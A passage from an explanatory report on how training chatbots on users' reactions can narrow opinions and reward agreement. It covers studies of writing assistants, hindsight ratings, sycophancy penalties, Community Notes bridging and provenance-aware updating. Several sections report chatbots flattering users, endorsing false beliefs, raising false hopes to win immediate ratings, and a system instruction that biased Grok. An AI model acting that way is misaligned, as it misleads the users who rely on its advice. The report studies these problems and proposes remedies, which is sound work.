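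A platform can introduce such a bias by changing one instruction to the model, without user reactions or further training. The same team tested the instructions behind a feature on X that uses Grok to explain posts. With 39 posts on each side of the abortion debate, 35% of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts supported the post, compared with more than half for pro-life posts. Most of this difference came from an instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without it, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

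### Discussions that AI agents join

People may respond differently to a model that takes part in a conversation than to one that writes for them. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment in which 221 students discussed Thanksgiving memories over four days in nine threads. Three threads had only human participants, three also had ordinary AI agents, and three had agents with invented personas. In the threads with agents, one agent got a chance to respond after every two human comments.

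The students' posts were less alike when agents were present. Their average similarity was 0.40 in the human-only threads, 0.30 with ordinary agents and 0.31 with persona agents. Discussion in the human-only threads kept returning to football and Thanksgiving meals with friends, while discussion in the others also covered games, films and other holidays.

The agents may have had this effect by replying to people. In the human-only threads, 63% of participants who posted received no reply, compared with 27% in threads with ordinary agents and 21% in threads with persona agents. The ordinary agents asked a question in 68% of their comments. For instance, a student whose dog had eaten the holiday meal came back to tell the rest of the story after an agent asked about it. Questions about a person's own experience tend to bring out details that nobody else would write.

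The result is promising, but each average comes from only the first 15 human posts in each of three threads, so one thread mostly about football could account for much of the difference. For example, two threads at 0.35 and one at 0.50 would average 0.40. Chakraborty and colleagues also measured only the human posts. In their separate simulations of Reddit discussions, comments by ordinary agents had an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.23 for real commenters. A discussion in which agents wrote most of the comments could therefore be less varied overall, even if the human posts were more varied than usual.

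Still, this result is compatible with Padmakumar and He's. In their experiment, people's own sentences stayed as varied as before, and the similarity came from sentences the model had written. A tenant who asks a chatbot to write her letter to the council is therefore more likely to send one that resembles other people's than a tenant who has the chatbot ask her questions about her flat.

### From words to opinions, and from annotators to users

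Most of these results concern wording, topics or ideas, which can become less varied without anyone changing their position, as can the concepts in WildChat. The main points that Padmakumar and He counted are closer to opinions than metaphors are, because they include the reasons people give. If fewer reasons circulate, undecided people have fewer to consider, and a small group's argument may drop out of the debate. A study of essays can't show whether this happens.

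There is better evidence that writing with a model can change what a person thinks when the model favours one side. Padmakumar and He cite experiments by Jakesch and colleagues and by Bhat and colleagues in which deliberately slanted writing assistants shifted users' opinions. A model that is merely repetitive might have a weaker effect, or none on questions where its usual suggestions favour both sides equally.

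It is also uncertain whether these findings apply to models trained on feedback from ordinary users. InstructGPT learned from paid annotators, while the preference pairs for Olmo 3 came from other models or from a GPT model's judgements. None of these studies trained a model on users' live reactions and then measured the variety of its ideas. Meta's experiment with hearts came closest, but its reported results were about tone and length.

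Jiang and colleagues give a reason to expect that training on any pooled ratings will narrow what chatbots say. They had 25 people rate each of 750 replies and found that reward models predicted the average rating less well when the raters disagreed, or when several replies were about equally good. If a reward model scores one of two equally popular replies higher, a chatbot trained with it will learn to prefer that reply for no good reason. Some of the drop in accuracy is statistical, though. Even an excellent reward model would look worse on replies with nearly equal ratings, because there is less variation to predict, and an average of conflicting ratings is less precise.

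Users' live reactions could partly discourage repetition in a way that annotators' choices don't. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may tire of the phrases it repeats and stop rewarding them. But this only works when a single person notices the repetition. If a thousand tenants each receive the same argument once, none of them has reason to mark it down for being repetitive.

### Whether personalisation restores variety

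Giving each person a different model seems an obvious remedy for a shared one. The theory in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* supports this up to a point. Suppose every writer moves a share $\lambda$ of the way from their preferred style towards the model's, and a share $\rho$ of the feedback that updates a personal model comes from its own user. In the long run, the difference between any two writers, as a fraction of the difference between their preferred styles, is

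$$1-\lambda \ \text{ with a shared model}, \qquad \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\rho\lambda} \ \text{ with personal models}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a shared model halves the differences between writers. Personal models that take two thirds of their feedback from their own user preserve 75% of the differences, and models that learn only from their own user preserve all of them.

The first formula is the same whether or not the shared model keeps learning from its users, so under these assumptions the feedback loop changes which style people converge on but not how close together they end up. In the simulations described earlier, diversity fell further when the model kept learning because writers differed in how readily they conformed and because of how diversity was measured.

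The second formula never exceeds 1, so personalisation can preserve people's existing differences but can't add to them. The formula also leaves out what each person reads. Suppose there are four good arguments about the rent limit. A shared model might give everybody the first, while personal models give the tenant the first and the landlord the second. With personal models, people in the town hear two arguments between them instead of one, which counts as more diversity, but each person still hears only one. A model that gave both the tenant and the landlord all four would show each of them more views, even though its replies to them would be identical.

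Varied instructions may not make a model's ideas very varied. When Chakraborty and colleagues gave their simulated agents personas based on real Reddit users, the average similarity of the agents' comments fell from 0.54 to 0.46, which closed about a quarter of the gap with human discussions. Adding more personas from underrepresented groups changed some of the topics but left similarity at 0.46. The agents were talking to one another, so this is only indirect evidence about a chatbot that adapts to its user. But it suggests that a tenant and a landlord could have chatbots with quite different manners that still express much the same ideas.

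## Using feedback without rewarding agreement

Giving everyone a personal chatbot changes whose agreement deployers reward, but they still reward agreement. They could instead ask for ratings at a different time, combine ratings differently, or stop counting a user's opinion as new evidence when it came from the chatbot. Each option changes a different part of the feedback loop and has drawbacks.

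### Rating advice after seeing the result

Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that this rewards chatbots for raising false hopes. They propose asking for the rating after the user has learned what happened, which changes the first link in the feedback loop, the user's reaction.

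Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and it would be unethical to let people suffer from bad advice to collect ratings, so the researchers simulated the outcomes. In their main task, a chatbot advised shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. A language model played the shopper, chose a product and then found out whether it met the shopper's needs. This outcome depended on the product and not on the chatbot's claims about it, so the chatbot gained nothing by exaggerating.

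The researchers trained one version of a small Llama 3 model on immediate judgements and another on judgements made in hindsight. Two hundred people then shopped with one version or the other. Their choices scored −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Result | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
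| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that counted only immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between the two versions.

Hindsight helped much less with sycophancy. On a standard test where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate judgements 0.700 and the hindsight version 0.667. People in the study who bought nothing also received no further information, so anyone the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase never found out that it was good.

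A television either has the resolution a shopper wants or it doesn't, but the effects of a rent limit could take years to appear, and the tenant and the landlord might still judge them differently. A deployer could ask the tenant a narrower question, such as whether the reply had prepared her for the arguments she heard at the council meeting. Asking her a month later whether she was satisfied wouldn't be enough unless she had since learned something that the chatbot didn't tell her.

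### Separating agreement from help

A cheaper option would be to ask users both whether they agree with a reply and whether it helped them. The landlord who liked a fair case for the rent limit could then record that he still opposes the limit. People can give different answers to such questions, as they did about the validating and challenging chatbots in Hall and Hart's experiment. Still, many users will probably find a reply more helpful if they agree with it.

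Someone other than the user could also rate the replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt does the rating, because that person shares any mistake in the prompt. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, deployers should be more cautious about ratings from users than from annotators.

A deployer could also leave the ratings alone and change the reward, by subtracting a penalty from any reply that endorses a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model agree more than it did at the start:

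$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right\}.$$

Here $m$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's agreeing or correcting replies. With one reply of each kind, the penalty equals the agreeing reply's lead, or zero if the correcting reply scores higher. In the earlier example of a one-point lead with $\beta = 3$, the penalty would keep the model's agreement at 50% instead of letting it rise to 95%. In tests with public reward models, agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts containing a user's mistake.

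Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with this penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The method requires software that can recognise agreement, which is difficult to detect when a reply supports the user only by omission. It also preserves whatever sycophancy the starting model had. It applies only to false beliefs, so it doesn't help a deployer decide how far to support the tenant's view of the rent limit.

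### Keeping groups' preferences apart

On policy questions, a deployer could change how it combines ratings from people who disagree. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports that training on a single averaged reward serves minority groups worse, although its experiments used controlled data and tested only the reward model.

One alternative gives the model each user's group label and trains it to reduce the largest error for any group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that a group that is never the worst served can still be far from the best result it could have had. Other methods, described in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), infer groups from patterns in people's choices without needing labels. Some alternatives to a single averaged reward are still at the preprint stage, according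 to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

All of these methods require data in which the groups choose different replies. One person who tells a chatbot about a bereavement might want a reply that draws on their faith, while another might want a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, their choices can't reveal this difference.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 models on the same everyday prompts. In English, the models' replies matched the values of only 41% of people. When a model wrote four replies to a prompt separately, on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking a model to write four replies together "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

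The researchers then trained models to favour particular values. Models trained on ordinary candidate replies did little better than the originals, while those trained on the more varied replies won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. An AI judge both chose the preferred replies and scored the results, so the experiment tested whether the data contained the necessary contrasts and did not measure whether people liked the trained models.

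Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the same method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of replies. Developers can use these judgments to study how people disagree about a reply. They can seldom do this with ordinary chat logs, because usually only one user sees each reply.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

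Bridging methods favour content that people with opposing views both approve of. The best-known example is Community Notes, the system on X in which users write notes correcting or adding context to posts, and other users rate them. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives its basic formula:

$$\text{predicted rating} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

The first two terms are the general average and how generous the rater is. The software uses only the ratings to place each rater ($f_u$) and each note ($f_n$) on a scale of viewpoint. If a note is popular only with its own side, the product $f_u f_n$ explains its ratings, so its helpfulness score, $i_n$, stays low. The fitting procedure also penalises large values of $i_n$ five times as heavily as large values of $f$, so a note's score rises only with approval that viewpoint can't easily explain. A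 note needs a score of at least 0.40 to appear.

Suppose 60% of a town supports the rent limit and 40% opposes it, and a chatbot could give three replies.

| Reply | Supporters approving | Opponents approving | Average of all users | Lower of the two groups | Midpoint of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for the limit only | 95% | 15% | **63%** | 15% | 55% |
| Evidence on both sides | 65% | 55% | 61% | 55% | **60%** |
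| "It depends on many factors" | 57% | 56% | 56.6% | **56%** | 56.5% |

Averaging approval over all users selects the one-sided reply. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a simple bridging rule, max-min agreement, which ranks items by their approval in the group that approves of them least, and here it selects the vague reply. If supporters are at 1 on the viewpoint scale and opponents at −1, the Community Notes formula scores each reply at roughly the midpoint of the two groups' approval (ignoring the other terms and the penalties). It therefore selects the reply with evidence on both sides.

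Bridging can therefore favour bland replies, but how much depends on the rule. Some evidence suggests that specific statements can also win approval from both sides. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), raters across the political spectrum gave more favourable ratings to notes written by language models than to notes written by people. These notes mostly concerned facts, though, and it may be harder to find a reply about rent policy that both sides like.

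More seriously, bridging can suppress true statements that one side dislikes. *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation did not get enough agreement to appear. A deployer would need to check facts separately and use bridging only for matters such as framing and which arguments to include.

The basic formula also captures only one line of disagreement. X uses a single viewpoint scale to avoid fitting noise, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). If that scale mostly reflected party, a reply about the rent limit could score well because tenants in both parties liked it, even if landlords in both parties hated it. People could also manipulate the scores by pretending to have opposing views. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists some of X's extra defences, such as software that detects cliques of users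 who rate together.

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose training models on ratings from a diverse community like the one that rates Community Notes. To do the same for a chatbot, a deployer would have to show each reply to several people or predict how different groups would rate it.

Group labels such as party or religion are sensitive data, and a viewpoint inferred from ratings may be too. A deployer could limit collection to a paid panel whose members agree to share their views. Community Alignment's annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, so ten hours' work from each of 1,000 people would cost $280,000 to $900,000 in pay. A large company could easily afford this, but a small one might not be able to.

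### Counting repeated evidence once

In the lock-in model by Qiu and colleagues, the chatbot and its users both wrongly treat opinions that come back to them as new evidence. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid the chatbot's part of this mistake.

In one of the researchers' prompts, Ava checks a valve and reports that it is open, and Cleo reads her report and repeats it. The prompt gives the source of each report and how often each source has been right before, so Bayes' rule gives an exact answer, which Cleo's report shouldn't change. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to keep their answers the same after a repeated report and to change them by the right amount after a new measurement. They trained comparison versions only on the correct answers to individual prompts.

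After eight repetitions of the same evidence, the comparison versions' log-odds had drifted by an average of 1.01 and 1.11. A drift of 1 would move an answer from 50% to 73%. The specially trained versions drifted by 0.09 and 0.12, which is 91% and 89% less.

The researchers then simulated a loop of three rounds. In each round, the model gave its answer, and one to three simulated people repeated it back. More people did so when the model was more confident. Average drift fell by 71% for Qwen3-4B, from 1.33 to 0.38, and by 91% for Phi-4-mini, from 1.10 to 0.10. Both models also responded more accurately to a new measurement after the loop, so the reduction wasn't just a general resistance to changing their answers.

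Counting evidence only once could make a very large difference. In the earlier example, where trust was 0.2 in each direction, a resident's belief seemed to rest on 2.3 million observations after 21 rounds. If the chatbot had learned only from what residents had seen for themselves, the figure would have been 97.

Real users rarely say where their opinions came from, and may not remember. Huang and colleagues used no human participants, and they supplied this information themselves and assumed it was correct. Their models also read the repeated reports in the prompt, which is closer to how a chatbot's memory works than to training on thumbs-up ratings. A deployer could apply the same idea to training by giving less weight to an opinion if the logs show the chatbot recently suggested it to that user.

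### Giving people independent AI signals

The fifth link, from the model to its users, can also be changed. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, studied AI labels that predict whether a news story is true. In their model, people judge a story one after another, and each person sees the label and the earlier judgements. If everyone sees the same label and trusts it more than their own impression, they all follow it. A long row of matching judgements then provides no more evidence than the label alone.

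Each simulated crowd had 60 people whose own impressions were right 70% of the time. In a mixed crowd, 60% gave the AI too little weight and 40% gave it too much. The table compares one shared label with an independent label for each person.

| Accuracy of each AI label | Crowd accuracy, shared label | Crowd accuracy, independent labels | When the shared label was wrong, crowd still right | Same measure, independent labels |
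|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 99% | 19% | 99% |
| 60% | 77% | 88% | 55% | 83% |

Independent labels help because their errors tend to cancel out. If three independent labels are each right 85% of the time, the majority label is right 94% of the time, compared with 85% for three copies of the same label.

The main difficulty is finding independent AI signals. Different companies' models often give similar replies, and models that share training data may also share mistakes. The mixed crowd may also be a pessimistic assumption, since Lu and colleagues' analysis of an earlier experiment clearly placed only about 20% of people in the group that trusted the AI at least as much as themselves, and left another third unclassified. The simulation also concerned questions with true answers. For the rent limit, giving people different models might expose the town to more arguments, but nobody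 could measure that benefit as accuracy.

### Whether this is paternalistic

If people choose agreeable replies, a company that discounts their choices may seem to be deciding what is good for them. This objection is weakest when the company uses hindsight ratings, because those still come from users. The shoppers rated the misleading chatbot much lower once they knew more, and a company has good reason to prefer their later ratings.

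A company can also let its chatbot give someone the reply they want without training everybody's model on their reaction. A tenant who asks for encouragement before a council meeting can get it without making the chatbot more flattering to other people. OpenAI partly allows this by letting users choose the chatbot's personality.

The objection is stronger when no later fact can settle the question. Somebody has to decide how much a chatbot should challenge the tenant's politics, and bridging only moves that decision into the choice of groups and formula. But a company that maximises approval has also made a choice, since it favours the majority and the people who rate most often. It could at least publish its rule so users know whose approval counts.

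### An experiment on the whole loop

None of these studies followed real users through repeated updates, so they can't show whether any of the remedies would keep opinions diverse. A large deployer could find out, but not with an ordinary A/B test that assigns individual users.

Suppose a company picks half its users at random, trains its shared chatbot on their reactions, and then compares their opinions with the other half's. If the update makes people 5 points more confident, it affects both halves equally because they use the same chatbot, so the measured difference between them is zero.

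Two separate models wouldn't solve the problem if both learned from everyone's data. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines a test in which a large recommender system promoted newer content in some countries. Engagement with newer content was also higher in comparison countries whose users had similar tastes to those in the treated countries. The system had probably learned from the treated users and applied what it learned elsewhere.

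Training each model only on its own users' data would prevent this leak, but it would leave the company with just two models to compare. One might drift towards a particular opinion because of a few early ratings, and even with a million users per model, the company couldn't tell whether that would happen again. The company therefore needs many groups, each with its own model, as in the earlier design with 40 groups of volunteers.

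A stronger version would have three conditions, each with 200 groups of 10,000 consenting users. The six million participants would make up 0.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Each group's model would receive monthly updates for six months. In the first condition, the updates would use the group's own reactions. In the second, they would use annotators' ratings and accuracy checks, with no user reactions. In the third, they would use reactions from outside users who kept the original model. Comparing the first and third conditions would help separate the effect of a closed loop from the effect of training on any user reactions.

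The company would need to survey only 100 people per group. If surveys reach $m$ people in each group, and a share $\rho$ of the variation in opinion lies between groups, the effective sample is

$$\frac{\text{people surveyed}}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

If $\rho$ is 5%, a study with 200 groups per condition would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.07 standard deviations in average opinion between two conditions. With 20 groups per condition, the difference would have to be about 0.22 standard deviations for the same chance of detection, and surveying ten times as many people in each group would lower that only to 0.20.

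The groups still have to be large because agreement signals are scarce. If 10,000 people each send 20 prompts a week and give hearts as rarely as Meta's users did, they give only 200 hearts a week. The company would probably have to start with a shared reward model and adjust it for each group. Where possible, it should also base groups on existing communities, such as towns, because people in different groups may influence one another in conversation.

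As in the smaller design, the company would survey people's opinions and confidence every month, and at the end test how they respond to evidence against their views. The company should include people who had stopped using the chatbot, and track differences within and between groups. It would then return everyone to the original model and survey them again three months later to see whether any effect lasted.

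Participants would have to know in advance that their chatbot might become more flattering. The company should also test each group's model before every update and stop updating any that begins to endorse dangerous decisions.
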